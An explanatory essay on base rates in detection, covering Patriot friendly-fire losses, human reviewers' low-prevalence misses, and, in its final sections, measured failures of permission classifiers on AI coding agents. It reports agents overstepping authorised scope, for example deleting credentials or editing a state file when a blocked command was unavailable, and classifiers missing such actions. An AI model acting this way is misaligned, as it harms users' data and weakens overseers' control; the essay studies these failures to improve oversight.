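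Both rates are uncertain because there were only two losses. A 95% confidence interval for the underlying loss rate runs from about one per 170,000 sorties to one per 5,700, which would make between 3% and 45% of targets friendly. Sorties are also a rough denominator, because some flights never came near a battery while others passed several of the 60 that the coalition deployed. The Board estimates that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a failure rate of one in a million could have produced the losses.

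Pooling the eleven targets also hides a difference between two kinds of alarm. Patriot had classed the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so one of the ten targets with that label was friendly. It had classed the Tornado, also friendly, as an anti-radiation missile, and the Board's summary mentions no other engagement of a target with that label.

Patriot's record of nine out of nine leaves out the missiles it did not engage. The Arms Control Association counts 14 such Iraqi missiles. Four were out of range, one exploded soon after launch, and crews may have judged at least three others harmless. Patriot also stopped no cruise missiles, which radar operators can confuse with aircraft.

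Tests and exercises had shown the problem before the war. Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation, and that an April 2002 exercise again produced simulated engagements of friendly forces. Three months before the invasion, the US services approved the ALSA Center's manual *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), which followed an order to strengthen Mode 4 procedures. The Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises and that the Board remained puzzled why nobody had fixed it.

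### Why the Tornado looked like a missile

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery tracked it. The battery's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

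The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which might have given it another way to recognise the aircraft if the fault had not affected that mode. Querying again in Mode 4 would have added little, because a broken transponder does not reply however often a crew queries it.

The crew had about a minute, and the inquiry thought that, given more time, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's weapons or to recognising false alarms.

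Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, raised further doubts in The Register's *Patriot missile*. In his reading of the British report, the battery's data recorder was not running, so nobody can be sure that the battery queried the Tornado properly. He also asked how software could mistake a subsonic aircraft for a missile that flies at twice the speed of sound, and said that the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM. If he is right, there were no enemy anti-radiation missiles to detect, and every alarm for one would have been false at any threshold.

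The mix of aircraft may also have raised the false positive rate itself. A reporter with a Patriot unit described screens that showed missiles where there was nothing, and others that marked US aircraft as missiles. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol hypothesizes that two similar radars tracking one aircraft can create a false missile track. If he is right, adding batteries and friendly aircraft produces more false tracks as well as more chances to misread real ones.

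### Automatic operation and the number of missiles

The Board found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. It considered this design necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an extra check by an operator would prevent 90% of shots at friendly aircraft, but the delay would let 5% of real missiles through. The next table applies these percentages to 41,000 sorties, with Patriot's error rates held at their 2003 values.

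| Missiles | Share of targets that are friendly, without the check | Friendly aircraft the check saves | Missiles the check lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.2% | 1.8 | 45 |
| 90 | 2% | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 18% | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.8 | 0 |

The check saves the same number of friendly aircraft in every row because that number depends on how many friendly flights there are, but it lets more missiles through when there are more of them. With 900 missiles, the check is worthwhile only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is at least 25 times as bad as letting a missile through. With nine, it is worthwhile if shooting down a friendly aircraft is at least a quarter as bad.

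The Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to repair Mode 4, set up safe return corridors for aircraft, and connect air-defence systems so that crews share one picture of the sky. It did not name the ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft as the cause of the losses, because the data were often too limited to establish exact causes.

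Operators can have more control and still use automatic fire at times. The Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, so a battery may need automatic fire for some minutes and a slower procedure for the rest of the day. NATO already limits some airspace restrictions to set periods. Automatic fire could likewise expire unless a commander renews it, so that a setting chosen during an attack doesn't stay in force through the quiet hours that follow.

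Someone outside the battery also has to be able to intervene. Under the US doctrine *JP 3-01*, a higher headquarters normally lets units choose their own targets but monitors them and steps in when necessary to protect friendly aircraft. The battery that hit the Tornado was hard to supervise this way because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

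### When real attacks begin

The start of an attack shifts the base rate the other way. If a crew used to seeing 4,000 friendly tracks per hostile one now sees only 20 friendly tracks per hostile one, the probability that a silent track is hostile rises from 2.4% to 83%, and the crew is right to require less additional evidence before firing.

But the new base rate applies only to certain places and times. An air strike may provoke the enemy to attack just as the strike aircraft are flying home, so friendly tracks can multiply when crews most expect hostile ones. Returning aircraft are also easy to mistake for hostile missiles, because they descend towards the defended base or ship, as some missiles do.

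On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. A second missile from the cruiser passed just behind another F/A-18. Both crews survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. Hours earlier, the carrier's group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The crew then mistook the returning jet for another anti-ship missile.

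The cruiser's IFF was not working properly, and the sailors on duty did not know. Its data link had been failing for days, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "wrong" in light of all the information available. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, too little challenge from colleagues on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group as contributing factors. It does not mention the ratio of friendly to hostile tracks.

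Much less is known about two friendly-fire incidents in the 2026 war with Iran. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es on the morning of 2 March, local time, during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement gives no cause and says that an investigation was under way.

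Press reports citing unnamed sources have gone further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that investigators' attention had moved from ground-based missiles to at least one Kuwaiti fighter. The Wall Street Journal attributed all three losses to a single F/A-18, but TWZ could not confirm this. If a fighter was responsible, its pilot may have been able to identify the other aircraft by sight, which a missile crew cannot do. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should take this step.

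A third account comes from Iran. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) describes an Iranian state television interview with three men who said they had bombed a US base in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5s, and that their raid had confused the Kuwaitis into firing on the Americans. The men hid their faces, and their government has an obvious interest in the story. Even if they did fly the raid, they could hardly know what the Kuwaiti pilot was thinking.

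On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary investigation confirmed friendly fire, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The command attributed the incident to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after several Iranian drone and missile threats, in a statement quoted in Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026). It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16, and the full investigation continues.

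Iranian attacks preceded both incidents, but these accounts do not establish that crews mistook friendly aircraft for enemies because they expected enemies. A broken transponder or a missed radio call could cause the same loss at any base rate. An inquiry would need to find out how many friendly and hostile tracks were nearby, whether IFF was working, and what the people who fired believed.

### The argument for firing early

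Failing to fire at a real threat can also be fatal. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The deaths show how much harm a single missile can do, although a lower threshold would not have prevented them. The interception failed because of a software timing error that grew worse the longer the system ran.

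By comparison, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people in total. If every missile that got through killed 28 people, each would be about 19 times as bad as the average friendly loss, counting only deaths. That is far above the break-even figure of four in the nine-missile example, so the operator's extra check would do more harm than good even in Iraq. But most missiles do much less damage. The Board reports that no Iraqi ballistic missile harmed coalition forces in 2003. Commanders could not count on this beforehand, as they feared chemical warheads.

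The crew's own lives may be at risk too. According to FlightGlobal, the battery that hit the Tornado had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before and was monitoring up to 50 tracks. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the US finding that the crew had acted within existing procedures and rules. The crew had a minute to decide whether to fire, while the officers and engineers who set the computer's criteria had much longer. It would be unfair to expect the crew to work out in that minute that the criteria were too broad.

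A low threshold is defensible if failing to fire on a hostile object would do great harm and hostile objects of that kind are reasonably likely. With 4,000 friendly tracks per hostile one, firing on a track only because it is silent makes sense if a miss is more than 40 times as bad as killing a friendly crew. A suspicious flight path lowers that figure, but less so if friendly aircraft often fly the same way. If Iraq had no anti-radiation missiles, a low threshold for firing on them endangered the Tornado's crew without protecting anyone.

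Targeting friendly aircraft can also endanger the battery. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery's radar targeted a US F-16. The pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at the battery.

### Changing the mix of aircraft

Planners can also change the base rate by deciding where friendly aircraft fly. A safe corridor is a route on which crews expect friendly aircraft and hold their fire unless they have strong evidence. Suppose there are 40,000 friendly flights and 10 hostile ones, and that 95% of the friendly flights but only one hostile flight use the corridors. A silent track then has a 0.3% chance of being hostile inside a corridor and a 31% chance outside. Without corridors, the chance would be 2.4% everywhere.

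The corridor improves decisions without any change to the radar, because a track's position is now evidence of whether it is friendly. It also justifies different thresholds in different places. NATO's doctrine sets the lowest threshold in weapons free zones around important sites, where crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Such a low threshold is tolerable only if friendly aircraft stay out, so the doctrine routes them around these zones.

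Corridors fail if the people who draw them don't coordinate with the people who fire. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base, but whoever wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. An enemy who learns the routes can use them too, and under the NATO doctrine, planners should limit this risk. A damaged aircraft is a harder problem because the same damage can stop it from reaching the corridor and from answering IFF, which removes both kinds of evidence that it is friendly.

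Better equipment checks reduce the number of friendly aircraft that look hostile. A procedure already existed for returning with a failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew could not use it because they did not know about the fault. The senior officer who reviewed the British inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a test query to every aircraft after take-off. If such measures cut the share of silent friendly aircraft from 1% to 0.1%, a war with 41,000 sorties would have about 41 silent flights instead of 410.

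## Deferring to human reviewers

A system that can defer can either act on a case, do nothing, or pass it to a person or another process for review. Review prevents irreversible mistakes only if the system waits for the answer before taking any irreversible step and the reviewer decides better than the system would. A change in the base rate can alter human reviewers' error rates too, though designers often take reviewers' accuracy for granted.

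### Chow's rule

Suppose a review costs $C_R$ and always gives the right answer. If *p* is the probability that a case is positive, the system should defer when

$$\min\{\,p\,C_{FN},\ (1-p)\,C_{FP}\,\} > C_R$$

The left side is the expected cost of the better of the two immediate decisions. Chow described the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that paper with the cost-based version.

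Deferral is best when *p* lies between $C_R/C_{FN}$ and $1 - C_R/C_{FP}$. If a miss has a loss of 1, a false positive 10 and a review 0.1, the system should do nothing when *p* is below 10%, defer when it is between 10% and 99%, and act when it is above 99%.

These probability cut-offs stay the same when the base rate shifts, but different cases fall between them. The next table applies the cut-offs to 10,000 cases from the two-bell-curve detector.

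| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1%, corrected | Base rate 1%, old score cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores sent for review | 1.5 to 3.8 | 2.3 to 4.6 | 1.5 to 3.8 |
| Cases sent for review | 1,311 | 176 | 732 |
| Positives among them | 711 (54%) | 70 (40%) | 71 (10%) |

An operator who keeps the old score cut-offs after the base rate falls sends reviewers four times as many cases as necessary, and only one in ten of those cases is positive.

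A rise in the base rate is more dangerous. If the operator set the cut-offs at a base rate of 1% and the rate rises to 10%, a case just below the lower cut-off has a 55% chance of being positive, yet nobody reviews it. About 242 of the 1,000 positives fall below that cut-off, compared with 67 if the operator corrects for the new rate.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. For AI agents, good probabilities are hard to get even before a shift. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on four models for up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, so it is a weak trigger for deferral.

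### Counting the reviewer's errors

Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of positives and wrongly flags a share *f* of negatives, the expected cost of deferring is

$$C_R + p\,m\,C_{FN} + (1-p)\,f\,C_{FP}$$

With the costs above, deferring to a reviewer who misses 10% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives has an expected cost of 0.2, whatever the probability that the case is positive. Deferral is then the best option when that probability is between 20% and 98%, compared with 10% and 99% for a reviewer who makes no errors. If the reviewer misses 30% of positives, the range narrows to 25–96%.

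Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that take the reviewer's errors into account. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its reading of one X-ray and 70% sure of another, and a radiologist has time for only one. If the radiologist is right 55% of the time on X-rays like the first and 95% of the time on X-rays like the second, it is much better to send the second, although choosing by the model's uncertainty alone would send the first.

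*Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on learning to defer, found that the method gave higher accuracy than plain rejection at each deferral rate. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a way to train a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides whether the model or the expert should handle each case. If all errors are equally bad and review is free, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

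Most of these systems treat the expert's accuracy as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, the number of healthy women wrongly flagged would rise from about 17 to 28 per 100. The paper's method lets the rejector use the expert's recent record, and it made better decisions than the standard method in tests with simulated experts. In real use, the system can build that record only from cases it deferred and someone later verified. If outcomes took months to arrive or never did, the system would not detect that the reviewer had got worse.

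### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in the laboratory in 2005. When they reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011) reports that radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers during ordinary clinical work, but 12% of the same cancers when half the images showed cancer. Researchers had selected these cases, so 30% is not an estimate of the miss rate in routine screening.

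In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets by analysing millions of trials from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

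In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the effect to people demanding more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. This shift was about 1.8 standard deviations. They found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items, and no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

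The cost rule partly justifies the shift. A person who separates targets from other items as well as the two-bell-curve detector does would make the fewest errors by missing 7% of targets at a base rate of 50% and 51% at a base rate of 1%. By this standard, a rise to 30% is modest. But minimising the number of errors is the wrong aim when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a cancer or a harmful command.

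Lapses of attention may also cause reviewers to miss rare cases. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets at base rates of 10% and 50%. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, which is hard to distinguish from a stricter standard for reporting a target, because someone who answers "nothing there" without looking also makes more misses and fewer false alarms. The remedy would differ, though, since shorter shifts may help a tired reviewer more than a reminder about the consequences of errors.

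The size of the effect is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the others lacked data. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy.

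### Prevalence-induced concept change

People can also make the opposite mistake and widen a category as its members become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants for whom the share stayed at 50% did not change their judgments.

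The first experiment had only 21 usable participants, but the effect persisted in larger groups when the researchers announced the decrease in advance, when they made it abruptly, and when they asked people to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five who did so best. It also appeared in judgments of whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. When blue dots became more common instead, people counted fewer shades as blue.

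Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback determines which way people's judgements shift when a target becomes rarer. In their main analysis, 51 people judged coloured dots with and without feedback after each answer, while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People became stricter about calling a dot blue when they got feedback and more lenient when they didn't. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" more often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms.

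Concept change is less universal than the original results suggest. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe later work in which it appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. In another study, the effect shrank or disappeared when the researchers also widened the range of the rarer category. Caruso and colleagues report that in more realistic search tasks, such as spotting road hazards, withholding feedback removed the extra strictness without reliably making people more lenient.

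A fall in the base rate can therefore make a reviewer either more or less likely to judge a case as fraud. If fraud becomes rarer and a reviewer who gets no feedback starts counting more cases as fraud, more innocent customers lose their accounts at a time when a larger share of alerts is already false. If the reviewer becomes less willing to call a case fraud, more fraud gets through.

Deferral can distort the mix of cases that reviewers see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, using training data in which 3.2% of images showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

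Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred galaxy images each. People whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a balanced mix. When there are only two classes, misclassifying an image from the common class means assigning it to the rarer one, which concept change would also predict. Pesenti and colleagues instead favour the explanation that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers, like students who have marked "B" five times in a row.

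### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automatic classifier would replace most of these approval requests by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test comparing the classifier with user approval. Anthropic sells the product, so it had a clear interest in the result.

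An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

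The low-prevalence effect is a plausible cause, since only one command among dozens of prompts was dangerous. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, is another. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing reviewers a model's prediction moved their answers towards it. A designer can hide such a prediction until the reviewer has answered, but a permission prompt always contains the agent's proposal. The test cannot separate these causes from fatigue. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall during a session is based on comparing different people, who may have differed in other ways.

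The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not destroy their own work, so 13.6% may underestimate the rate for developers working on their own projects. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in this study, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100%. Still, the gap is large enough that a company should not rely on approval prompts as its main protection against irreversible commands.

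Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that people engage more when asked about the whole task, though they may just find more to object to in a plan.

Whether to ask a reviewer before running a command depends on how likely the answer is to prevent harm. If the reviewer stops every harmful command, asking is better than letting the command run when the probability of harm times its severity exceeds the burden of asking. If the reviewer stops only 13.6% of harmful commands, the minimum probability of harm that justifies asking is about seven times as high. If the reviewer stops 5%, it is 20 times as high.

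Claude Code returns to manual approval when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A run of blocks may mean that harmful commands have become more common. If so, the fallback gives more of the decisions to human reviewers, who missed most of the harmful commands in the test. Reviewers may pay closer attention after a run of blocks, but the test did not measure this.

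### When alerts exceed review capacity

Suppose five reviewers each work eight hours a day and need 12 minutes per alert, so together they can handle 200 alerts a day. A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate screens 10,000 cases a day. At a base rate of 1%, it produces 194 alerts, which the team can just manage.

If the base rate rises to 10%, the detector produces 1,040 alerts a day. The backlog grows by 840 alerts a day, and after five days it amounts to 21 days of work. To keep up, the team would have to review each alert in 2.3 minutes instead of 12.

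Delays begin well before that point. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from alert to decision as roughly

$$\frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}$$

This is a sixth of a working day at 194 alerts a day and a whole day at 199. A rise in the base rate from 1% to 1.05% is enough to cause this sixfold increase.

The cost of review in Chow's rule should therefore rise as the queue grows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems in which limited capacity makes the cost of deferral depend on the current state. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets upper and lower limits on how many cases people receive and tracks how much they have already handled. A system with 200 review slots should use most of them on the cases where review reduces expected cost the most, which may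 not be those that have waited longest.

A rise in the false positive rate to 9.5% would produce the same 1,040 alerts, so the operator should check a random sample before clearing the backlog automatically. One reviewer can check a sample of 40 in a day.

Alerts that nobody has reviewed still need a default outcome. If an agent's command runs unless someone objects within an hour, an overloaded team lets most commands run unread. For an irreversible action, the default should normally be not to act. When delay can also cause irreversible harm, the operator needs spare reviewers or a faster check prepared in advance.

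### Ways to improve review

One remedy is to plant test cases with known answers. Airports in many countries do this by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and telling screeners at once when they find one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Of 250 ordinary trials, 10% contained a T. Adding 50 trials that all contained one raised the overall share to 25%, and students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without a significant rise in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the added trials worked by making Ts seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

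Planted cases also measure the reviewer's current miss rate, which can rarely be determined from ordinary records. They may not improve detection of kinds of target that weren't planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted cases. A bank that plants only misspelled Russian names should not expect its reviewers to get better at spotting misspelled Arabic ones. Planted commands must also be unable to run, as in Anthropic's test.

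Feedback on every case can make reviewers more likely to miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in studies that gave feedback after each trial, probably because, when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. They found no reliable effect from summaries after a block of trials, but all the evidence on summaries came from one publication. Some researchers have reduced misses by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. An employer who kept doing this would probably lose the staff's trust, but prompt feedback on planted cases can be truthful.

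Asking reviewers fewer questions can help more than asking them to concentrate. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate decides which commands need approval. Reviewers then answer about 11 questions per 1,000 commands, and roughly one in 11 concerns a harmful command. The filter lets 5% of harmful commands through without review. But suppose reviewers stop 17% of the harmful commands they see when asked only about flagged commands, and 5% when asked about all 1,000, as in Anthropic's test. The filter then raises the share of harmful commands stopped from 5% to 16%. This is still poor protection, so the questions also need to be easier to judge. A prompt could state what the command will delete and whether a backup exists, instead of showing only the command.

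A second reader can help if the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 30% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives, independently of the other.

| Rule | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 30% | 5% |
| Flag if either reader flags | 9% | 9.75% |
| Flag only if both flag | 51% | 0.25% |

If a flag leads to an irreversible action, such as surgery, it makes sense to require both readers to agree. If a flag only stops a command or holds a payment, one reader's objection should be enough. Either rule doubles the work unless the second reader sees only some of the cases.

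Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second human searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which a second searcher did not. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of them. If the testers had stopped these commands at the same rate as the other dangerous ones, they would have stopped about 16. Requiring the testers' approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

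## Measured errors of AI agents and of the checks on their actions

Several groups have measured how often the checks that screen AI agents' commands make mistakes. The base rate, which is the share of an agent's proposed actions that its user would not want, is largely unknown in everyday use and can change with each new task.

### What moves the base rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes four ways an agent can end up proposing a harmful action. The agent may go beyond what the user asked for while trying to help, mistake a shared resource for a test copy, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic was not seeing the last of these in practice when it published the article in March 2026. The first two probably become more common when a company gives an agent a larger workspace or wider permissions,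 because the agent can then reach more things that the user did not have in mind.

The wording of a task strongly affects how often an agent goes beyond it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that holds both rubbish and the only copy of some database credentials. An agent that deletes the credentials while tidying the folder has gone beyond the task. Claude Code never overstepped in this way when the request stated what it was allowed to touch, but it did so 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that statement from the same requests.

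The rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7% across four products. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, it ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask its user, to 27.7% in a more permissive product. Switching models within one product changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how users identified what they wanted changed. Some requests named the target, while others referred to tickets (numbered entries in a task tracker). The next table shows the share of requests that led an agent to propose at least one action outside the permitted scope.

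| How the request identified the target | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| By one ticket | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| By a range of tickets | 38% | 63% | 34% |
| By a range of tickets, without the word "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

Each figure comes from only 32 requests, but the pattern is clear. An agent that makes no mistakes when users name every file could start making them when the same users give it whole batches of tickets.

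Researchers wrote these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the error rates are not base rates for live operation. The same is true of *SNARE* (2026), which reports unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks. The rates are also per task, not per action. If 17% of tasks contain one unwanted action and each task takes 50 actions, the base rate per action is about 0.3%.

### The classifier in Claude Code

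Claude Code's classifier checks commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, but not file reads or edits to the project's own files. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text planted by an attacker can lead the classifier to approve an action. A fast first stage decides whether to allow or block the action. If it would block it, a second stage reasons about the case and makes the final decision.

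In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. They missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. A block therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 208. The article gives no base rate, so the next table shows the results per 100,000 actions for three assumed base rates.

| Base rate | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
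|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 | 2% |

A low share of justified blocks is tolerable here because the agent usually finds another way to do the task after a block. A rise in misses is harder to notice. If the base rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, ten times as many harmful actions get through, but the number of blocks rises by only 18%.

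The share of sessions with a block is also weak evidence that a check is useful, because false positives accumulate over a session. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one block, as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

The miss rate is uncertain because the sample has only 52 harmful actions. At a base rate of 1 in 100, raising the miss rate from 9% to 30% lowers the share of blocks that are justified only from 70% to 64%, but it raises the number of harmful actions that get through from 90 to 300 per 100,000 actions. The true miss rate may also be higher than the measured 17%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample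 leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which could well be harder for the classifier to detect too.

The first stage alone misses 6.6% of harmful actions and blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage lowers the rate of false blocks by about 8 percentage points but raises the miss rate by about 10. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that trade is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false block. At 1 in 100, the limit falls to 77. Deleting a production database is easily more than 77 times as bad as making an agent try again, so at that base rate the first stage alone is the better check against such deletions.

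### Deliberately ambiguous tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same product in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or its risk was not. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose files it may delete. The agent made 253 changes, and the system let through 81.0% of the harmful ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

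BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, reports that auto mode blocked 27 of 142 harmful actions and missed 115. It did not check 93 of the 253 changes, because they were edits to the project's own files, and these unchecked edits account for 51 of the misses. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited a file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect as the command. Among the 160 actions that the classifier checked, it missed 64 of 91 harmful ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 harmless ones (31.9%).

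On these tasks, the classifier blocked 30% of the harmful actions it checked and 32% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.93, so a block was no evidence of harm. Even so, 55% of the actions it blocked were harmful, because 57% of all the actions it checked were harmful. Someone who knew only that 55%, the predictive value, could mistake the classifier for a moderately good check.

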